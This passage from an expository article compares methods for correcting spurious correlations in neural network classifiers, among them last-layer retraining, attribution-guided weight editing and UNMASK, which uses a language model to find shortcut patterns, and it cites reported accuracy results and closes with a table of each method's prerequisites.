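Bender and colleagues tested last-layer retraining with 1,000 images and a very strong spurious correlation. On the pictures of squares, it raised average accuracy over the four groups only from 51.1% to 52.1%, while their own method reached 94.5%. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, where size is a naturally occurring spurious feature, last-layer retraining raised accuracy from 65.9% to 73.3% and their method raised it to 83.9%. They gave the rival methods perfect group labels, but in most experiments their own method used the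 oracle, an unbiased network, as its teacher. A developer who already had such a network would have little reason to correct a biased one.

Delzer and Bender, who both worked on that method, again found it the most consistently effective in their later comparison. Methods that use explanations generally did better than those that didn't. They also tried to get group labels automatically by clustering the network's highlights, but this worked poorly for complex features and very small groups. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can help the worst group, but the model remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

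*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs even fewer labelled cases. It edits the weights of one layer so that a picture with the misleading cue produces the same internal activity as a copy with the cue removed. A single cleaned picture can be enough, but someone has to identify the cue first.

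### Finding shortcuts automatically

*UNMASK* is meant to work without this knowledge. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that shouldn't matter for the task, each written as a line of code. *UNMASK* runs every pattern on the training texts and keeps those linked to a label in two separate parts of the data. It then sorts texts into groups using the patterns that pass the edit test, and these groups replace the hand-made labels in last-layer retraining.

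On the toxic comments, this raised one classifier's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% and lowered its average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues got a similar worst-group accuracy, 70.1%, with hand-labelled groups. Replacing the language model's proposals with the words most strongly linked to a label, filtered the same way, gave a worst-group accuracy of 68.2%. On sentence pairs, last-layer retraining with the automatic groups was no better than ordinary training, but a different correction that used the same patterns raised accuracy by 12.6 points on a test designed to catch reliance on word overlap.

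The ten patterns from the toxic comments included names for religious and other groups, as intended. They also included derogatory language, which a detector of toxic comments surely should use, and the edits confirmed that the classifiers used it. *UNMASK* relies on the language model that proposes the patterns and the one that approves the edits to separate legitimate patterns from spurious ones. It also can't find anything that doesn't fit in a line of code, such as a topic or a writing style.

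At hospital A, it could probably find T, which is easy to express in code and to delete from a note. The outcome for asthma is less predictable. The program will treat asthma as a shortcut if the language model classifies deleting "history of asthma" as leaving the correct label unchanged, and will otherwise leave the dangerous pattern in place. Either way, the model still lacks the information that asthmatic patients survived because they went to intensive care.

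| Approach | What someone has to know or supply in advance |
|---|---|
| Flags from people | How the data came about, and a display that includes the feature |
| Last-layer retraining | Which feature is spurious, and group labels on a set with enough exceptions |
| Generated counterexamples | The right answer for each altered picture, and a program that makes realistic alterations |
| Weight editing | The misleading cue, and at least one cleaned example |
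| UNMASK | No particular feature, but a language model that can tell which patterns are irrelevant |
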